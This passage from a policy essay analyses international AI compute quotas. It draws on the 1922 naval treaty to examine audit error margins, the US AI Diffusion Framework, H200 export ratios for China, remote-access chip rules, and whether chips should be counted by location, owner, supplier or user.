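2. **Classification.** The company converts different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. A mixture of AI and human reviewers then sorts the jobs into capabilities work and everything else, and the company estimates how much compute stood idle.
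3. **Disclosure.** The company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. It also describes a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that it did not count as capabilities work.
4. **Audit.** An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

Dean and Larsen want the disclosure to carry legal consequences. It would first be part of the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires of large developers, and later move to financial filings or a dedicated law, where a false statement could bring real liability.

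They illustrate the policy with a company that cuts its capabilities work from 66 to 20 percent of its compute:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Total for capabilities | 66% | 20% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Checks for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
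| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Compute for customers rises about 2.7-fold, so under this policy civilians get more AI in the short run, but the models later improve more slowly. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would add a year before an intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration of progress once AI does most AI research. They think this delay probably isn't enough to prevent a disaster and want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable. They also say they are not very confident in any given detail.

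The proposal needs a workable definition of capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, think the boundary is too fuzzy for a perfect test. They would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up progress, and they would ignore activities that use little compute. If reviewers find some exemptions too hard to judge, such as the one for narrow safety work, Westover and Sheffield would drop them. The naval powers had a similar problem with the phrase "not specifically built as fighting ships", and in 1930 they switched to criteria based on speed and number of aircraft. Regulators may make a similar switch, although a computing job has fewer outward features than a ship.

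A limit on use doesn't remove the need to count chips, either. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that auditors have to confirm both that the compute they can see follows the declared shares and that there is no compute they can't see. A use quota therefore brings back the problem of undeclared chips and adds the problem of checking how declared chips are used. Dodge and Hochberg's remark about inventory applies much more strongly to a use quota than to a quota on possession.

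The second problem may be technically solvable. Power readings for a whole site can't identify AI training, but *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports that measuring the current to an individual chip can distinguish training from declared inference. When chips alternated between the two, the method detected the switching in a median of 3 seconds. It needs reference measurements, and it would not by itself separate inference for customers from inference for a company's own research.

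Opinions differ on how soon such tools will be ready. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things outsiders can verify now or will be able to soon. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey whose author claims no expertise, concludes that the tools are not ready to deploy, so a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centers down. The two views are compatible if a cooperative company could show its allocation now but a suspicious rival state would demand much stronger proof.

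Some limits on use need no quota. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve future models. Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) estimates, with great uncertainty, that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Like the 35,000-ton limit on battleships, a waiting period is the same for everyone. Auditors would still need to see all the compute to be sure that no hidden chips were running the new model early.

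### What a 6 percent error would mean

Dean and Larsen discuss a range of ways a company could try to evade an audit, such as hiding, mislabeling or outsourcing work. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even if companies had strong reasons to cheat. Their summary doesn't specify what the 6 percent is a percentage of, which makes a large difference.

Suppose two states each have 10 million H100-equivalents, and a treaty lets each use 2 million of them for capabilities research. One state complies exactly, and the other cheats as much as the audit allows. If the audit's margin of error is 6 percent of declared research compute, the cheater gains 120,000 H100-equivalents, for a total of 2.12 million, and the difference hardly matters. If the margin is 6 percent of all compute, the cheater gains 600,000 and has 2.6 million, or 30 percent more than its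 rival. That excess is close to the one-third by which Japan's Mogami-class cruisers exceeded their declared weight. If algorithms improve 3x a year, the extra compute is equivalent to a little under three months of algorithmic progress.

On the second reading, a stricter quota makes the same error more serious:

advantage from cheating = audit error ÷ quota, both as shares of all compute

| Quota for capabilities research | Honest state | Cheating state | Advantage |
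|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 6.6 million | 7.2 million | 9% |
| 20% | 2.0 million | 2.6 million | 30% |
| 15% | 1.5 million | 2.1 million | 40% |
| 6% | 0.6 million | 1.2 million | 100% |

An audit that is good enough for a mild slowdown could therefore be far too weak for a near-total halt to research.

Equal quotas are even harder to verify when the parties' total stocks differ. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts American AI compute at about nine times China's. Suppose the United States has 9 million H100-equivalents, China has 1 million, and each may use 200,000 for capabilities research. An audit error of 6 percent of each country's compute could hide 540,000 on the American side but only 60,000 on the Chinese side. The United States could then be using as many as 740,000, nearly four times its quota, and China would have little reason to trust the audit. Limiting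 each country to 20 percent of its own compute would avoid this problem, but the quotas would no longer be equal, with 1.8 million for the United States and 200,000 for China.

Open defection is a more serious weakness than a small hidden excess. Under a 20 percent quota, a state with 10 million H100-equivalents would have more than 7 million serving customers or doing other permitted work. If it was willing to cut off those users, it could move most of that compute into research within days, without making new chips or building data centers. A long notice period would help little unless the treaty also made conversion slow.

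Article XIV suggests a way to do that, since it banned preparations for conversion but left the merchant ships in service. The equivalent for data centers would be to ban the equipment that makes a customer-serving site useful for training. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes one such measure, replacing the fast cables between racks of chips with ordinary connections. The fast cables carry about 400 gigabytes per second. Connections at 100 megabytes per second, 4,000 times slower, would still let the site answer customers in text. A large training run across many racks would become very slow, however, and restoring the fast cables would take physical work that an inspector could notice. Experiments small enough to fit in a single rack could continue.

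## American chip quotas of 2025 and 2026 and the role of private owners

A limit on research or on data center cables would mainly affect companies, because they own most of the world's AI chips. In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the United States issued a rule known as the AI Diffusion Framework, which set chip quotas for companies and for most foreign countries. The rule is the closest any government has come to enacting a set of compute ratios, although no other government agreed to it.

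### Country allocations in the AI Diffusion Framework

The Bureau of Industry and Security runs export controls for the Commerce Department. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a license to send powerful AI chips to any country, including chips that foreign factories made with American technology. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave the aim as keeping the technology from moving offshore while ensuring that "the world's AI runs on American rails".

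The rule divided countries other than the United States into three groups. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* puts the number of capped countries at about 120.

| Group | Members | License applications | National cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allies | 18 destinations, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | Presumption of approval; most local companies needed no license | None |
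| Middle group | About 120 countries, including Brazil, India, Poland and the United Arab Emirates | Presumption of approval up to the cap, then denial | 790 million TPP for 2025–2027 |
| Embargoed | Countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Iran and Russia, plus Macau | Presumption of denial | No allocation |

The cap is set in total processing performance (TPP), the export-control measure of a chip's computing power. An H100 scores 15,824, so the cap of 790 million TPP equals about 49,900 H100s. The law firm Perkins Coie, in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, rounds this to 50,000.

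*The Parting Blow*, from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, notes that every country in the middle group got the same quota. India, with more than 1.4 billion people, could import one H100 for every 29,000 people, while Luxembourg, with fewer than 700,000, could import one for every 14. The naval ratios roughly followed the size of existing fleets, whereas the chip quota did not depend on any characteristic of the country. The uniform figure probably mattered little to most countries in the group, since few had plans for 50,000 chips.

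The national cap also covered much less than its name suggests. It counted only chips that arrived under ordinary licenses from 2025 onward, and the rule offered other ways to get them:

| Buyer in a middle-group country | Limit in TPP | Limit in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Any one small buyer, without a license | 26.9 million a year | 1,700 a year |
| All buyers with ordinary licenses, together | 790 million for 2025–2027 | 49,900 |
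| The same buyers, if their government gave security assurances | Up to 1.58 billion | Up to 99,800 |
| Each nationally validated company | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |

Validated companies had passed American vetting and met strict security standards. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), their chips did not count against a country's allocation. A country with three such companies could therefore have held about a million H100s in 2027, some twenty times its allocation. The cap worked mainly as an incentive to accept American security rules.

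Some of those security rules resemble the verification methods that researchers propose for a treaty. Validated companies had to report their chips at each facility to the bureau twice a year. In the rule's operative text, reprinted in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), the bureau also asked national applicants how they would prove that chips had not left the country. It gave as an example the speed-of-light location check, which uses response times from nearby secure servers.

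The bureau explained the company limits as cluster sizes about twelve months behind what the most advanced training would need. It published them three years ahead so that industry could plan. The limit for one validated company grew 2.7-fold between the end of 2025 and the end of 2026, then rose to 320,000 H100s and stayed there through 2027. The country allocation didn't grow. The bureau planned to review the figures for later years annually. If the world's stock was about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and kept growing 3.3-fold a year, the share held by a country that filled its allocation would have fallen from 0.25 percent to about 0.02 percent in two years. Japan's 315,000 tons kept its relative value for longer because the other navies' totals were fixed too.

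### One company under the rule

The framework's rules for companies came closest to a ratio. An American or allied company could apply for a universal validation, which let it build data centers almost anywhere without a license for each shipment. In return, it had to keep its chips in certain proportions, measured by total processing performance (TPP).

Take a hypothetical American cloud company that owns chips worth 1 million H100s:

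| Where the chips are | Rule | Number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| United States | At least 50% | At least 500,000 |
| United States and the 18 allies together | At least 75% | At least 750,000 |
| All middle-group countries together | At most 25% | At most 250,000 |
| Any one middle-group country | At most 7% | At most 70,000 |

The company plans to put 600,000 chips in the United States, a combined 200,000 in Japan and Britain, 100,000 in the United Arab Emirates, 60,000 in India and 40,000 in Brazil. It passes the first three tests, since 60 percent of its chips are at home and 20 percent are in the middle group. But the Emirates would have 10 percent, which is 30,000 chips more than the limit.

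The company could move those 30,000 chips to an ally, or it could keep them in place and grow, because the limit was a share of all the chips it owned. To hold 100,000 chips in the Emirates, it would need a total of 100,000 ÷ 0.07, or about 1.43 million, so it would have to add 430,000 elsewhere. For each chip in a single middle-group country, a company had to own about thirteen elsewhere.

This favored companies that were already large. A rival with 100,000 chips could place only 7,000 in the Emirates under the same validation. The rule also favored the United States as a location, but only through its requirements for American companies. A Japanese company had to respect the 25 and 7 percent limits, but it did not have to keep half of its chips in Japan and could have put all of them in Texas.

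### Objections and withdrawal

Companies that sell and rent chips, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle, objected to the framework, according to The Digital Insider's *US slams brakes on AI Diffusion Rule, hardens chip export curbs*. They argued that the rule would slow innovation, burden businesses with paperwork and make American companies less competitive, and they doubted that it would keep chips out of China. Governments in the middle group resented their second-class status, and some critics feared that these countries would turn to Chinese suppliers.

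The objectors had sales to protect, which is a reason to check their claims but not to dismiss them. The doubt about China is only partly convincing. Much of the suspected smuggling ran through countries that the caps would have covered. Megaspeed, the Singapore company that American investigators are examining, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025. Even if each was only as powerful as an H100, that is nearly three times what all of Singapore's ordinary buyers could have received over three years. The cap would at least have forced someone to ask questions earlier. Chinese suppliers could not have replaced Nvidia soon, because China's factories were making a very small share of the world's new compute. The diplomatic complaint seems the most solid of the three, because Poland and Portugal, both NATO members, were grouped with countries that had no American alliance.

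Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it was dropping it. The Commerce Department said the rule would have burdened companies and damaged relations with other countries (Nextgov/FCW, *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls*, 2025). It also called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler one (Jenner & Block, *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*).

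Commerce had issued only a press release, though, which told its officials not to enforce the framework. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether that was enough to end it. GAO's May decision, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), found that the framework was still legally in effect and that Commerce had not taken the steps needed to repeal it. It also found that the decision not to enforce the framework was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

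Commerce sent a draft replacement rule to other agencies in late February 2026 but withdrew it in March, according to Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) says that the bureau planned to formally repeal the old rule by the end of September. Its quota provisions were still in the regulations on 26 August, according to CustomsMobile, a site that tracks customs rules.

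The framework was far from a treaty. Japan received its 315,000 tons in a bargain that also bound the United States, and it kept that right until two years after a signatory gave notice to end the treaty. An American agency set India's quota of 49,900 H100s, accepted no limit on American chips in return, and could stop applying the quota without notice. American control over supply made the quotas possible. Such control lets one government divide chips among others without their consent, but only while they have nowhere else to buy.

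### Half as many H200s for China

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved customers in China. The H200 has the same processing power as the H100, with more and faster memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory speeds below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

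An applicant's sales to China must not delay any American order or use factory capacity that American customers need. The chips must not go to military users, the buyer must screen anyone who uses them remotely, and an independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment. The United States also receives 25 percent of the revenue (Covington, *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports*, 2026).

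One more condition works like a ratio. For each chip model, total shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of the total shipped to customers in the United States for use there. Both totals run from the model's launch to the date of the application:

greatest shipments to China = ½ × shipments to American users since launch

In naval notation this is 5:2.5, which would put China's share below Japan's share of battleships and above those of France and Italy. But the naval ratio governed what each power held. This one governs one company's sales of one product, so the ratio of what the two countries hold can quickly diverge from it.

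Suppose American owners hold 9 million H100-equivalents, of which 2 million are H200s, and China holds 1 million. Nvidia may then sell China up to 1 million H200s.

| What happens next | American stock | Chinese stock | Ratio of holdings |
|---|---|---|---|
| China buys nothing | 9 million | 1 million | 9:1 |
| China buys its full million H200s | 9 million | 2 million | 4.5:1 |
| It does so, and Americans add 9 million H100-equivalents of newer chips | 18 million | 2 million | 9:1 |
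| It does so, and adds 1 million from its own factories or from smugglers | 9 million | 3 million | 3:1 |

All four outcomes comply with the same rule. Newer American chips are too powerful for China to buy under it, so they raise the American stock without raising China's allowance. Chips made in Chinese factories don't count under the rule either. Because the limit covers only a few older models, it doesn't move total holdings toward 2:1. A half-share rule covering every AI chip that either side acquired would slowly do so, whatever the starting point.

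A sales ratio is much easier to check than a ratio of holdings. The seller knows both numbers, so nobody has to count chips in China or search for hidden ones. A sales ratio also removes the reason to design a chip like the H20 for the Chinese market alone, because a model with no American sales has an allowance of zero.

The allowance is only a ceiling. Commerce may refuse a license even when Nvidia is below it, and China may decline to buy. Within hours of the rule's release, Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, noted that David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, had said that China was "rejecting" the H200 and outwitting the American strategy. This is an American official's reading of Chinese policy and deserves some caution, but a refusal would make sense for a government that wants its companies to depend on Chinese chips. China may therefore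 have a strategic reason to leave an allowance unused, whereas the United States left much of its naval tonnage unbuilt for lack of political will.

The January policy still stood in the middle of 2026, when Miller & Chevalier reviewed the year's changes.

### Private shipyards and William Shearer

A navy's ships belonged to the state, so the naval powers didn't have to divide their quotas among private owners. Parliaments voted the money for the ships, and an admiralty decided which to scrap. Private companies built many of the ships but owned none of them once they were in service.

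The 1922 treaty had to cover private shipyards too, or a government could have let one build an oversized battleship and bought it later. Article V therefore prohibits the parties from acquiring capital ships above 35,000 tons, and prohibits the construction of such ships "by, for, or within the jurisdiction of" any party. "By" covers a state's own dockyards, "for" covers ships it orders from anyone else, and "within the jurisdiction of" covers every private yard on its territory, whoever the customer is. Each government had to make its own companies comply.

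A compute treaty could borrow Article V's wording to limit single training runs or data centers, but using it to limit national totals would count some chips twice. If an American company kept 100,000 chips in Japan, they would count against the American quota by owner and the Japanese quota by location. This overlap did no harm in Article V, because a ship that was too large broke the rule whichever government was responsible for it. The naval treaty could count fleet totals by owner because each ship belonged to one navy. A compute treaty would have to choose between owner and location. Mixing the two gets complicated, as it did in the Diffusion Framework, which used a company's headquarters for some limits and the location of its chips for others.

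Shipbuilders had no vote on the quotas, but they had a strong interest in them because fewer warships meant fewer orders. The best-known attempt to act on that interest came to light in 1929, when William Shearer, a campaigner for a larger American navy, sued three shipbuilding companies for $257,655 in unpaid fees. According to Time's *National Affairs*, Shearer claimed that he had spent heavily to "break up" the 1927 Geneva conference on cruisers and other smaller warships, and that the companies had paid $25,000 and promised much more.

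The lawsuit embarrassed the companies. President Hoover said publicly that their responsible directors could surely not have been party to such dealings, and asked for an explanation. Bethlehem Steel replied in a letter (American Presidency Project, 1929) that its leaders had not heard of Shearer until December 1927, months after the conference, and that they had at first called the rumor of a paid agent false. Time's *Army & Navy* reports that the Senate ordered an inquiry with a budget of $10,000.

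Clinton Bardo, president of the New York Shipbuilding Corporation, told the senators that the three companies had paid Shearer about $46,750 in all, according to the Australian Press Association. Bardo said nobody had authorized Shearer to enter the cruiser dispute. The shipbuilders had also spent $143,000, about three times what they paid Shearer, to promote a 1928 law favoring merchant shipping. Bethlehem's chairman, Charles Schwab, called hiring Shearer "most unwise" in testimony quoted in the Australian Press Association's *Big Navy Propaganda*.

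It is unclear how much Shearer achieved. Shearer had reason to exaggerate in the lawsuit and to understate at the Senate hearing. Under questioning, Shearer no longer claimed to have broken up the conference, according to the Australian Press Association's *Naval Propagandist*. But Drew Pearson, a reporter who had been at Geneva, said Shearer was often with the naval experts and was a real influence against Anglo-American goodwill, according to the Poverty Bay Herald's *U.S. Naval Scandal* (1929). Viscount Bridgeman, who had led the British navy's ministry at the time, complained of "gross misrepresentation" of Britain's aims. In *Against Britain*, a newspaper report of October 1929, Bridgeman recalls saying that Britain would not dispute American parity and says someone deliberately twisted the remark.

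The conference would probably have failed anyway, because the gap between the British and American demands was not the work of publicists. Shearer's work in Washington may have mattered as much. In a letter to the president of the Newport News shipyard, which the United Press Association's *American Shipbuilders* describes, he took credit for influencing the Senate's debate on a bill for fifteen new cruisers.

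In the Shearer affair, shipbuilders could lobby, feed stories to the press and push for a larger program, but they could not refuse to scrap a battleship because they did not own it. AI companies have the same means of persuasion and also own the chips. A government that wanted to cut their stock would have to order them to give up property worth many billions of dollars, and they could go to court, demand compensation or move new projects abroad before the order took effect. They would not need to hire a lobbyist in secret, as the shipbuilders hired Shearer, because governments would have to consult them openly on almost every technical detail.

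### Dividing a national quota among companies

An international agreement could set a chip quota for the United States and leave Washington to decide how many chips each American company may hold. China would face the same task, though its government has more direct control over large companies and owns some of the big buyers, such as the telecom operators.

Suppose the American quota is 6.25 million H100-equivalents, as in the earlier 5:3 split of 10 million. Three companies already hold 3.75 million, 2.25 million and 1.5 million, for a total of 7.5 million, and a new company wants 100,000. Suppose also that the right to hold one H100-equivalent for a year is worth $5,000, an invented price that helps to show who gains.

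The easiest method politically is to allocate by past share. Each of the three companies keeps five-sixths of what it has, which leaves them with 3.125 million, 1.875 million and 1.25 million. The newcomer gets nothing. If companies may trade their rights, it can buy 100,000 for $500 million a year, but only from a competitor that may not want to sell. The largest company receives rights worth $15.6 billion a year for free. The 1922 ratio was also based largely on existing fleets. In both cases, the reason is that the consent of those who already have the most matters most.

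Moving the reference date by twelve months could also change past shares completely, because at the current rate of growth most of the world's compute is less than a year old. If companies expect quotas based on past shares, they will buy as many chips as they can before the reference date. A reserve would soften the effect on newcomers. The European Union's carbon market, which for years gave away most industrial permits based on past activity, set some aside for new plants. A reserve of 5 percent here would be 312,500 H100-equivalents, enough for three companies the size of the newcomer.

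In an auction, old and new companies pay the same $5,000 per right, the newcomer can get its 100,000 without a rival's permission, and the government collects about $31 billion a year. But the newcomer needs $500 million before it has earned anything, while its rivals can pay from existing profits. A large company might also bid for rights it doesn't need. If a new competitor would cost it more than $500 million a year, buying those 100,000 rights is a good investment. An auction would therefore need a limit on how many rights one company may hold.

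Auctions suit chips better than they would have suited battleships. Since a chip lasts about four years, the government could sell a quarter of the rights each year, each valid for four years. Companies could then count on using a new chip for its whole life, and about 1.56 million rights would be open to newcomers every year. With battleships, only a twentieth of the total would have become available each year.

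The third possibility is a **license** from an agency, for which the Diffusion Framework is a detailed model. It approved orders from qualified buyers until the national allocation was full, then refused the rest. Each application needed a real purchase order, and a license normally lapsed after a year, so nobody could hold part of the quota without using it. This is close to first come, first served. It would help companies that already had money and a place in Nvidia's queue, while a company founded after the quota had filled would have to wait for another owner's chips to fail.

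The framework protected very small buyers by exempting purchases of up to 1,700 H100s a year. The limit applied to the ultimate parent company, so a large buyer couldn't multiply the exemption by setting up subsidiaries. A domestic quota could include the same exemption, but it would not let a newcomer compete with the leaders. If 1,700 H100s ran for a year at half their top speed, they would perform about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly a nineteenth of the compute used in one of the largest training runs of 2025.

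An agency could instead choose on merit, such as by preferring companies with good security or a strong safety record. It could also keep room for new entrants, which neither past shares nor a plain auction would do. But every license would then be worth a lot of money, and its value would depend on the opinion of a few officials. At $5,000 per right, persuading them to move 1 percent of the quota from one company to another would be worth about $310 million a year.

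## Warship transfers and rented computing power abroad

A treaty would have to specify which chips belong to which nation before Washington or Beijing could divide a national chip quota among companies. Navies had a similar problem, because private yards built warships for foreign customers and navies sometimes sold ships to one another. Articles XV to XVIII of the 1922 treaty were meant to stop warships from moving out of one navy's total and into another's.

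### The battleship that belonged to three navies

In 1911 Brazil ordered the battleship Rio de Janeiro from the British shipbuilder Armstrong. By late 1913 Brazil could no longer afford the ship and sold it, unfinished, to the Ottoman Empire, which renamed it Sultan Osman I. Britain seized it in the first days of August 1914, when an Ottoman crew was already in England to collect it, and took it into the Royal Navy as HMS Agincourt. Britain was then on the verge of war with Germany but at peace with the Ottomans, who had already paid for the ship.

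Britain seized a second Ottoman battleship at the same time, and Germany offered a replacement. On 16 August the battlecruiser Goeben and the light cruiser Breslau joined the Ottoman navy through a largely nominal sale, since their German crews stayed aboard. In October both ships took part in an attack on Russian ports that brought the Ottoman Empire into the war.

Transfers like these could have upset a ratio. Agincourt weighed about 27,500 tons, which was 5 percent of the later British quota and 9 percent of the Japanese one. The treaty text in Foreign Relations of the United States covers each route:

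| Article | Rule for the signatories | Practice it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| XV | Their yards may not build a warship for an outsider above the treaty's limits for that type | Oversized ships for foreign customers |
| XVI | They must promptly report the contract, the keel-laying and the size of any warship they build for an outsider | Foreign orders that rivals might overlook |
| XVII | In wartime, they may not use a warship that their yards are building for another power or have not yet delivered | The seizure of Agincourt |
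| XVIII | They may not give, sell or otherwise transfer a warship so that it could join a foreign navy | The sale of Goeben |

A power at war could suspend Article XVIII after giving notice, but not Article XVII, so the treaty would not have stopped a country at war from repeating the Goeben sale. In peacetime, though, Article XVIII barred countries from selling a surplus battleship to a friendly country instead of scrapping it, a tempting option because they could buy it back in a crisis.

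Ships built for countries outside the treaty did not count against any member's quota. Brazil could have ordered a 35,000-ton battleship from a British yard, but Britain would have had to announce the order and could not have taken over the ship.

These rules were enough because a warship's owner and user were nearly always the same state. The ship's location didn't matter, since a British battleship at Malta was still British. An AI chip can be in one country, belong to a company from another and be used by a developer from a third. The developer can change from hour to hour without anyone selling or moving the chip.

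### Chinese developers in foreign data centers

The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four engineers from a Chinese company had flown to Malaysia that March with training data on hard drives in their suitcases. The company had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center. At the usual eight chips per server, that is about 2,400 chips.

In November 2025 the same newspaper traced about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to a data center in Jakarta. The Indonesian telecom company Indosat had bought 32 racks of them for about $100 million, and its customer was INF Tech, a developer based in Shanghai.

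Both cases are tiny compared with a world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents. Much larger companies also rent computing power abroad, but less is known about how much. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, names ByteDance and Alibaba among the companies that train language models on American chips in third countries, but doesn't say which countries or how many chips they use.

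For years, American law treated renting a chip differently from buying one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which issued the chip quotas of 2025, concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). But since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips go to a site elsewhere, according to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). The January 2026 rule in the Federal Register set a presumption of denial for such companies' sites outside China. A Chinese developer was therefore unlikely to get a license for chips at its own site in Malaysia but could legally rent the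 same chips at another company's site there.

Members of Congress tried to close this gap. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring remote use under export control law. The milder Cloud Security Act, introduced in June, would let cloud providers report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

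The administration acted first, with a BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes it in detail. The rule covers data centers anywhere in the world that provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold equals about 758 H100s. At half their top speed, they would perform about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, which is 2.4 percent of one of the largest training runs of 2025. Both cases in the Journal would have been well over the threshold.

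For a Chinese-headquartered company that wants advanced American chips in Malaysia, the position has changed as follows:

| What the company wants | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| To buy chips for its own site | License needed, with a presumption of denial | The same |
| To rent at a data center that stays below the threshold | No license | No license under the remote-access rule |
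| To rent at a data center that exceeds it | No license | License needed to supply or keep using the chips for this purpose |

The rule controls the supply of chips and doesn't treat renting computing power as an export. A data center that already served such customers above the threshold has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license, or it may lose access to future chips. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). It also requires licenses for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States and the exporter files monthly reports. It formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Framework, including its limits on placing chips abroad.

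BIS (2026) says the rule aims to bring remote access into line with existing controls on physical shipments. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that on 17 November, two days before the rule took effect, China's commerce ministry warned of countermeasures. Malaysia said its data centers must comply (CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). It had good reason to say so, because countries that tolerate evasion risk penalties under the American rule, such as import restrictions. It is too early to tell how many Chinese customers will leave.

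### One data center under four rules

Suppose a treaty sets national compute quotas, and the chips in one data center must be counted against a country's quota. The data center is in Malaysia and holds 100,000 H100-equivalents. A Singapore company owns it, an American bank financed it, Nvidia supplied the chips, and a Chinese developer rents all the chips. The United States has a quota of 6.25 million and China 3.75 million, as in the earlier 5:3 split. Malaysia and Singapore have additional quotas of 150,000 each.

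| The treaty counts chips by | Quota that the data center uses | Share of that quota |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Malaysia's | 67% |
| Owner | Singapore's | 67% |
| Chip supplier | The United States' | 1.6% |
| User | China's | 2.7% |

**Location** is the easiest of these to inspect, but it lets a large state use small states' quotas. If Chinese developers rented ten such data centers in ten countries, they would add a million H100-equivalents to China's 3.75 million. The real ratio would move from 5:3 to 5:3.8 without any country exceeding its quota. Some small states might sell their unused quotas, as some already register foreign merchant ships for a fee.

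A location rule can also hurt the host. Malaysia would have only 50,000 H100-equivalents left for its own hospitals, banks and universities. CNA reports that the country has attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021, and much of that would be worth little if the quota was already full. The United Arab Emirates would have a bigger problem. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025) describes an agreement for a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi and imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Under a location rule, the Emirates would need a quota large enough to cover all of those chips, whoever used them.

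Counting by **owner** resembles the naval system most closely, but a chip can change owners on paper within hours. If Singapore's quota were full, the company could sell its chips to a firm in a country with room and lease them back. Tracing each firm to its ultimate parent, as American export rules do, would expose the simplest of these arrangements. Honest transfers could also cause trouble. If the Singapore company defaulted on its loan and the American bank took the chips as collateral, 100,000 H100-equivalents would immediately move into the American quota. And if Singapore told the company to reduce its chip holdings, Malaysia would be left with a half-empty building and power lines it no longer needed.

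Counting by **supplier** would be practical because there are few suppliers and they know what they sold. But American companies design most of the world's AI chips, so most chips would count against the American quota. Every chip sold to Malaysia would leave one fewer for use at home, giving the United States a strong reason to stop exporting. Countries with no chip industry would depend on that decision. A developer could get around a full quota by switching to a supplier from another country. Suppliers could also dispute which country's quota applies to them, since Nvidia, for example, designs its chips in California and has most of them made in Taiwan.

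A rule based on the **user** comes closest to counting the compute each side can use, which is what the ratio is supposed to divide. It is also the hardest rule to check, because users can rent through other companies. The Chinese company in the suitcase case reportedly rented its servers through a newly registered Malaysian firm. The treaty would also have to define a user. When a student in India asks an American chatbot a question, it makes more sense to count the compute as American, because the American company controls the model and decides what else the chips do. The rule could also hurt the host country. If China reached its quota, Beijing might order the developer to end its lease, and the Malaysian data center would lose its only tenant without having broken any rule.

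A user quota would also need to limit peak use of rented chips, not just the yearly average. Suppose China's developers rent 3 million H100-equivalents for one month and none for the rest of the year. Their yearly average is only 250,000, but a month on 3 million chips is enough for a very large training run. The naval treaty didn't need a peak limit because navies did not rent battleships for short periods.

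The American rule of November 2026 uses all four tests. It depends on where the customer is headquartered, applies only to chips under American jurisdiction, singles out five locations and gives easier terms to American recipients. One government can combine the tests because it is deciding what to allow and does not have to add up each country's computing power. In a treaty with quotas, the same combination could count the Malaysian data center four times.

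If the purpose is to keep a ratio between rivals, the user rule seems the best of the four, with a count by location to check it. Malaysia would report 100,000 chips on its territory and say who rents them, and the chips would count against China's quota. Malaysia's report should match China's, and an inspector could investigate if it didn't.

### Training across several sites

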